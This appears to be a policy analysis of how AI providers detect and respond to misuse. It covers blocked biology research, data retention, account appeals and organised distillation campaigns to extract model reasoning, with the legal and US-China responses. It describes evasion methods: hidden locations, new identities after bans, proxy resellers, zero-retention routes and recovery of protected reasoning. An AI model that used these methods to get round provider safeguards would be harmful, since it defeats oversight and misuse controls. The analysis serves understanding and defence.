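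Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld the names of people, institutions and countries. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein found the involvement of a military institution concerning, and the company chose caution because missing a real weapons programme could have severe consequences.

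Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, went further and called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published evidence supports only the narrower claim that scientists with links to state institutions hid their locations and got help with dual-use research. Hiding their locations reveals little about their purpose, since anyone in an unsupported country has to do so to use Claude. One researcher's request that Claude keep the identity of the proteins vague in progress reports is more suspicious, but scientists may also keep unpublished work secret for ordinary reasons.

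Anthropic's broader search supports this caution. The company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in what it calls adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic cites its rule on supported regions as the ground for the bans in the two toxin cases, which let it act without determining the users' intent. This makes the bans easier to justify, but it leaves open what Anthropic would do about the same work in a country it serves. There, it would have to decide whether the research itself broke the usage policy, and a ban could cut off a vaccine laboratory's access.

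By closing accounts, Anthropic may have slowed people down, but it could not stop a laboratory from working. According to Anthropic, the operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days of the May bans and was using new identities within weeks. The research also continued, and Claude gave editorial help with its results. The subheading on the republished Times article goes further than Anthropic's own account in saying that Anthropic shut down the work.

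The company concluded that a classifier cannot tell what a scientist intends in such technical fields, and that its strongest biology abilities should be available only through verified access. Weber reached the same conclusion. The toxin cases support this view because the classifiers worked as designed and still could not distinguish medicine from weapons.

### Keeping and reviewing the evidence

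Anthropic could investigate the bird flu project because it could examine weeks of messages together. For a customer with zero data retention, the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. Classifiers can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but the provider can't search past messages for a pattern.

The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention after the bans. Anthropic therefore argues that safe access to its strongest biology abilities requires some data retention. This is one reason for its 30-day rule on Fable 5.2.

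Providers may keep flagged material much longer. In its 2025 privacy guidance, Anthropic said it could keep prompts and answers flagged as violations for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI normally kept abuse-monitoring logs for API customers for up to 30 days unless the law required longer. Thirty days is enough to investigate a recent campaign. Keeping records for two years lets a provider recognise someone who returns under another name, but it also leaves records of mistaken flags exposed to theft or court orders for longer.

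Human review further reduces privacy. A reviewer may need to read a conversation to understand why a virologist asked a question. Anthropic's investigators saw unpublished grant applications and quarterly progress reports, and Anthropic notes that researchers inadvertently disclosed secrets that could be valuable for defence. These disclosures benefit public safety, but they would also worry any honest laboratory whose work triggers a flag. A provider can limit the intrusion by showing reviewers only the flagged conversations, recording each time they view one, and requiring a reason before they open others.

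Some safeguards don't require storing a conversation's text. To keep a conversation on its fallback model, for example, Anthropic stores only the model's name and a hash, a short code computed from the text. The server can use the hash to recognise the conversation when it resumes, but cannot reconstruct the text from it.

In 2026, OpenAI began a pilot of monitoring that does not store prompts. With such a system, a provider could keep a count of biology flags for each customer and ask for an explanation when the count rises. The count would be weaker evidence for a ban than the conversations themselves, because ten flags might come from ten attempts to get weapons instructions or from one virology paper attached to ten questions. A banned customer would also have no stored conversation to cite in an appeal. The provider could let customers keep the text and choose whether to show it to a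 reviewer, though the reviewer would need a way to check that nobody had altered it.

### How an appeal works

A refusal doesn't close a user's account, so a user who disagrees with one can report it through "Send feedback" in Claude's apps instead of filing an appeal. Anthropic uses these reports to make its classifiers more precise but does not promise a decision on each one. This is reasonable for an isolated mistake, but it is frustrating for a biologist who is wrongly blocked every day.

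Users can ask Anthropic to review a ban only after it takes effect. ConductAtlas' *Account Termination Without Notice* interprets Anthropic's usage policy as guaranteeing no notice, appeal or time to correct a problem before termination. Immediate termination makes sense against a network that could extract thousands of traces during a notice period, but it makes less sense for an established business with one faulty template, which could receive a warning and a deadline for fixing it.

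An appeal is useful only if the user knows why the account was sanctioned. If Anthropic had told the agricultural customer that its conversations about fertiliser were the problem, the customer could have explained them. That explanation would not have helped if the real reason was an unsupported location or a suspicious payment.

Providers have some reason to be vague, since explaining in detail how they detected an extraction campaign would help its operators avoid detection next time. But they can name the rule, the approximate date and the kind of activity without revealing the signals that led them to the account. A message such as "repeated requests for protected reasoning from your refund software on 3 November" would show the shop what to fix but give an organised copier little information it didn't already have.

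The EU's Digital Services Act sets a higher standard for companies that host users' content. When they restrict an account for illegal content or a breach of their terms, they must give the user a clear reason, including the facts and the rule behind the decision, whether automated tools played a part, and how to challenge it. Online platforms, which publish users' content, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and cannot decide them by automation alone. Small companies are exempt from some of these duties.

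Anthropic publishes reports under the Act only for certain Claude.ai features that it considers covered by the law. A user banned over a shared page might therefore be entitled to more explanation than one banned over a private conversation about virology. A provider could still choose to give both users the same explanation.

Organisations also need a way to appeal when their administrators have lost their accounts. A provider could block all use of the model but let a verified administrator see the bills, download records and file an appeal. An attacker would get no further answers from the model, and an innocent company could at least stop paying for a service it can't use.

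## Investigating organised extraction and using the law against it

Bans and appeals usually concern one account at a time. A company that wants to copy a model can run thousands of accounts and replace the ones it loses, so the provider has to work out which accounts belong together and who controls them. The provider can then close the whole network, warn other providers and perhaps take legal action.

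### Linking accounts that look separate

Investigators look for similar prompts repeated across many accounts. In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with fully explained reasoning. This would be an ordinary request from one customer, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest organised extraction.

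Accounts can also share features unrelated to their prompts, such as a payment method, a network or hours of activity. Anthropic found synchronised traffic and shared payment methods among accounts it linked to DeepSeek, which suggested that someone was dividing the work between them. Linked accounts may also change their behaviour together. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign it attributed to MiniMax, another Chinese developer, the campaign moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Hundreds of unrelated customers are unlikely to switch the same kind of task at the same time, even though many honest developers try a new model on its first day.

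One feature shared by two accounts proves little, and even several can match by chance. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and any two unrelated accounts have a 1% chance of using the same payment service, a 1% chance of sending similar prompts and a 1% chance of keeping the same hours. If these chances are independent, only about one unrelated pair in a million will match on all three. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 500,000 pairs would match by coincidence. Investigators therefore need large groups of accounts that all match one another, because such groups rarely arise by chance.

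Large groups of accounts can still have an innocent explanation. Three hundred students on one university network might send nearly identical questions the night before a deadline. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) cautions that busy corporate software can produce some of the same signals as a copying campaign, so volume alone is not enough to identify one. The accounts' behaviour over time helps to tell the difference. The students would stop after the deadline, and they would not return under new names if the provider closed their accounts.

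Even a sound link may identify only a reseller. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic's September report describes accounts that carried requests from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, as well as from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi. An investigator who treated everyone in such a network as one operator would blame some customers for the conduct of others.

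### Four requests per account, or 43,000

Three disclosures from 2026 show how differently campaigns can spread their requests. In February, Anthropic reported on DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. In September, its figures for five campaigns added up to about 190 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. Alibaba accounted for about 80% of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, posted on 30 September, describes the company's own case, and Tom's Hardware gives the post's figures for the two busiest days.

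| Disclosure | Period | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: three developers | Not given | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Anthropic, September: Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | About 43,000 |
| OpenAI, September: one extraction pattern | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

On its busiest day, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests, or about 860 per account. The users in OpenAI's July case averaged about two a day. A daily limit of 500 requests per account would have interrupted Alibaba's accounts without affecting those users, while a limit low enough to stop them would have made ChatGPT useless for everyone else. Moonshot's traffic to Claude would also have stayed well under the 500-request limit. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380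 accounts, or between five and six per account per day.

The average of 43,000 is rough and may be too high. Anthropic mentions the 3,500 accounts in connection with the peak, but it also describes two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000. If Alibaba used 8,500 accounts in all, the average would be about 18,000. OpenAI's figure may be too low, because it covers only requests that fit one pattern and the same users may have sent many others. Neither correction brings the two campaigns close enough for one limit to work.

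Earlier figures for the Alibaba campaign fit the later ones less well. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that Anthropic told two US senators in June that almost 25,000 accounts had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The growth in volume is plausible, because reaching 151 million by the end of July would have taken about 2.2 million exchanges a day after 5 June, below the reported peak. The fall in the number of accounts is harder to explain. Alibaba may have concentrated its traffic on fewer accounts, or Anthropic may have counted accounts differently in the two documents.

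### Attempts and successful extraction

The 16,000 requests for reasoning might have produced thousands of reasoning traces or very few. OpenAI said that the activity in July was "not necessarily successful", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company gave no success rate. OpenAI also did not say which models were involved or how many users were linked to Moonshot.

Anthropic's totals raise a different problem because they include exchanges made for several purposes. Zhipu, a developer known outside China as Z.ai, made more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June and used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems. The companies could therefore have obtained far fewer reasoning traces than the total of 190 million exchanges.

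A low success rate in an early test can also wrongly suggest that safeguards are working. Anthropic rejected the vast majority of the 12,000 requests that one lab sent to try out extraction techniques, but the lab then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked.

Showing that a company trained a model on what it collected takes further evidence. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows this. It may have seen some of the work directly. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which would have given Anthropic unusually good records.

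### Testing the attributions

In February, Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request). Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services.

Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata in Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. A match with a named employee is hard to explain innocently, while a shared network address might belong to a reseller with many customers. Timing is weaker evidence still. Most of the requests to Claude began as Xiaomi's free trial of one of its own models was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended the trial partly to collect conversations for distillation. But companies also extend free trials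 for marketing reasons. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the matches.

OpenAI has published less. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, and that it did not know whether all of the activity was related. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company gave no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot. When he asked for more, OpenAI declined "for security reasons". That is a fair reason to keep detection methods private, but it means that only OpenAI's own statement supports the accusation.

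The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies said the campaigns dated back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the American models each company had targeted.

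The Chinese state newspaper Global Times objects in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory contains no evidence. A list of targets is indeed only a claim. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, or they may have relied heavily on reports from the American companies. If they did rely on those reports, the advisory adds less independent support than one would expect from three agencies.

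In July, Moonshot denied that distillation had produced its Kimi K3 model and told Chinese media that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial came before either company's September report and does not address whether people connected with Moonshot sent the requests. Both sides could be right, since Moonshot could have collected a lot of material that contributed little to K3.

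### Why resemblance proves little

Similar answers from two models do not prove that one developer copied the other's model, partly because a developer can acquire a model's style without contacting its provider. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Researchers also build training sets from commercial models' answers, and a second team can use such a set without knowing much about its origin. The Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, describes how a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024 selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train a version of Qwen.

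Two models' answers can resemble each other for reasons other than training. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anyone who compared the two models during that period might have found identical phrasing because Claude had written both answers.

The effect of distillation on Chinese models is also in dispute. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have closed part of the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. CNAS explains how even limited copying could have a lasting effect. A model that first learns from a stronger model's solutions can solve more of the problems in later reinforcement learning, so it goes on to learn from harder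 examples.

Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law and AI in July, cited DeepSeek as a reason for doubt because Anthropic had counted only 150,000 exchanges from a company with some of China's best models (Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). That argument weakened in September, when Anthropic reported more than 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek over 14 days in July. But the new figure doesn't show what DeepSeek gained from the exchanges, and DeepSeek's earlier models came out before this campaign.

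### Sharing indicators between providers

Each provider sees only the part of a campaign that reaches its service. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up when the safeguards got in its way, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. The other company's model solved security exercises while Opus graded its solutions. Each company might have mistaken its part of the work for something harmless, such as practising for a competition or marking homework.

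Providers can fill such gaps by exchanging indicators, the technical details that help another company recognise the same operator. Anthropic shares them with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI shares them with other model providers. OpenAI also gave its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels, and warned that other systems in which customers' software carries the reasoning might have related weaknesses. Such a warning can help a provider before anyone has attacked it, unlike a list of suspicious accounts, which helps only if the same people return.

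Sharing indicators can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a software company and three other providers block it because of that flag, the company loses access to every leading model at once and may have to appeal four times. A provider should therefore treat an outside indicator as a reason to review an account, and base its decision on what it finds.

Competition law creates another difficulty, because the companies sharing this information are rivals and could use it to agree on which customers to refuse. Sokhansanj suggests antitrust guidance or a narrow legal exemption for sharing threat information. The guidance could build on an existing US exemption for cybersecurity information, but when he wrote, Congress had extended that exemption only to 30 September 2026.

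Cloud companies and resellers often hold the missing evidence. A cloud company that sells access to Claude knows who pays the bill, while Anthropic may know more about patterns in the requests. The American agencies say the six Chinese companies used cloud services and reseller networks as well as direct accounts, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. In July, OpenAI worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts that sent requests through them. It has said its next step is to give models hosted by partners the same protections as its own service, which implies that partner-hosted models did not all have those protections in September.

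Anthropic describes proxy services that open accounts under false identities, resell access in countries where Claude is not available, and save their customers' conversations to sell as training data. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to harvest conversations. This is reasonable, although a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can already get them easily.

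The customers of such services have the least protection. One engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company thought they were using Kimi, but their requests reached Claude, along with internal code and working login credentials from several Chinese companies. Anthropic's investigators could see this material, although the engineer had never chosen to deal with Anthropic. Providers need to remove such details before sharing evidence from a reseller's traffic.

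### Whether distillation is theft

Sokhansanj argues that "theft" is the wrong word for distillation. Stealing a model means breaking into the developer's systems and taking the weights or source code, whereas a distiller only sends prompts and keeps the answers. The distiller may well have broken the provider's terms of service, but Sokhansanj objects that if every such breach counted as theft, the word would have no limit.

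The table applies US law to the main claims a provider might make. The difficulty listed under contract is an inference, and the others come from Sokhansanj.

| Area of law | Possible claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer broke a ban on training competing models | The provider has to identify the company behind a false account and bring it to court |
| Copyright | The copier reproduced the model's answers | An answer generated without enough human authorship has no copyright, and copying it doesn't copy the model's code |
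| Patent | The copier used a patented method | Distillation doesn't in itself copy a patented method |
| Trade secrets | The copier obtained information the provider keeps secret | Ordinary answers are available to any customer |
| Computer misuse | The copier got around a restriction on access | Breaking the terms of service is generally not enough |

Trade-secret law may not cover distillation. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a US appeals court allowed a claim over the mass scraping of online insurance quotes, although anyone could look up a single quote. The defendant had allegedly taken enough of a private database to threaten the plaintiff's business. Sokhansanj thinks the case doesn't extend to distillation, because a model's answers are not entries in a database and the case also involved copied code.

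He added that the position would be different if distillers could get full, non-public reasoning, but said there was no evidence that they could. By the end of September, there was some evidence. Outside researchers had recovered protected reasoning from commercial models, and Anthropic had accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing the same with Claude. A provider that encrypts its models' reasoning and refuses requests for it can argue much more convincingly that it made reasonable efforts to keep that reasoning secret.

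The developer would still have to persuade a court that the traces are valuable secrets. A single trace about a customer's arithmetic problem hardly seems like one, but a collection of a million might be. Courts have given little guidance so far. Sokhansanj mentions one lawsuit that treated jailbreaking as the theft of trade secrets, but it settled before the court reached the question.

He sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer misuse. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted part of the Act as limiting which information a person may access, regardless of their reason for accessing it. A company that opens an account in its own name and trains a rival model on the answers has therefore probably broken its contract but not this law.

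The case changes if the provider closes the account and the company returns under a false identity, because the company has then evaded a decision to exclude it. That could bring civil or criminal consequences. Using someone else's stolen access key puts the company in a still worse position. In *United States v. Cuomo*, another appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's details on a public website to reach protected records. Stealing keys or payment cards is also theft in the ordinary sense, though the victims are the people who owned them.

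Sokhansanj therefore wants the law to focus on false accounts and evasion. He warns that if Congress declared distillation itself to be trade-secret theft, the definition could spread to private lawsuits and let a few large companies stop smaller ones from learning how models behave. AI developers have themselves learned from published research, open software and other people's writing. Fortune (2026) similarly compares Anthropic's complaints with its 2025 agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion over claims that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The settlement doesn't excuse the use of stolen cards, but it weakens any claim by Anthropic to own whatever others learn from its models.

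Safety could justify stronger rules if copying spreads dangerous abilities. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. OpenAI's student-model study had mixed results for hacking. Sokhansanj suggests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation should test whether copying spreads these abilities and whether openly available models already provide the same help. Its findings would be more credible than research by companies that benefit commercially from restrictions.

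### Washington's measures

The US government has made many threats over distillation but imposed few direct penalties. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" copying in an official memo. ASIS International quotes his claim that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection". He expected copying to become a poor long-term strategy as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reports that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

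Also in April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would provide for sanctions. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or as a foreign policy tool than as a way to stop distillation. Their effect would depend on how much a company relies on American suppliers, and a company that already uses false accounts to hide has shown it can manage without official permission.

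In July, officials from the US Commerce Department raised their complaints with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale copying that amounted to theft. Foreign organisations on the Entity List generally need a licence to receive American technology.

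*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the government had put no Chinese developer of open models on the list over distillation. The next major restriction, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, covers certain data centres outside China that provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Under guidance from 1 December, some operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

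Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that anti-distillation measures would affect Chinese developers sooner than limits on computing, because those developers use other models' outputs to refine models they have already trained. Limits on computing would do more to delay entirely new models. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November and is late, and a source told Reuters that the new rule could delay it into 2027. Pressure from both kinds of measure grew in the same months, so the delay is little evidence of how well the anti-distillation measures work.

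### Beijing's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the joint advisory the day after it appeared. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but said it was willing to discuss AI in the dialogue the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold.

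The two governments hardly disagree about distillation itself. Kratsios has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models, and the American agencies also accept it as a legitimate method. Elon Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. Chinese researchers have been open about it too. In 2025, researchers at Alibaba published a paper describing how they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

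The ministry also accuses Washington of double standards, since American companies have reported distilling Chinese models. However, the developers of many of those models released them openly for others to use. Musk's testimony is a better example of a double standard, because OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models. If the US government punishes Chinese companies for breaking such terms but not American ones, the complaint has some merit.

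It has less force against the charges of fraud. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports a partial answer from the ministry, which said that some American companies were abusing their market power by putting overly broad geographic restrictions and other unfair conditions in their user agreements. A Chinese company that cannot buy access openly has a reason to hide its location. But an unfair restriction would not justify paying with stolen cards, or passing customers' private conversations to a foreign company without telling them.

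The Chinese government has reasons to defend distillation, because distilled models are cheap to run and suit its plans for manufacturing. In January, eight government agencies issued guidance that supports distillation for industrial uses, though Chinese policy documents do not tell companies to copy American models. Chinese developers seem unsure what is allowed. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers have recently asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output.
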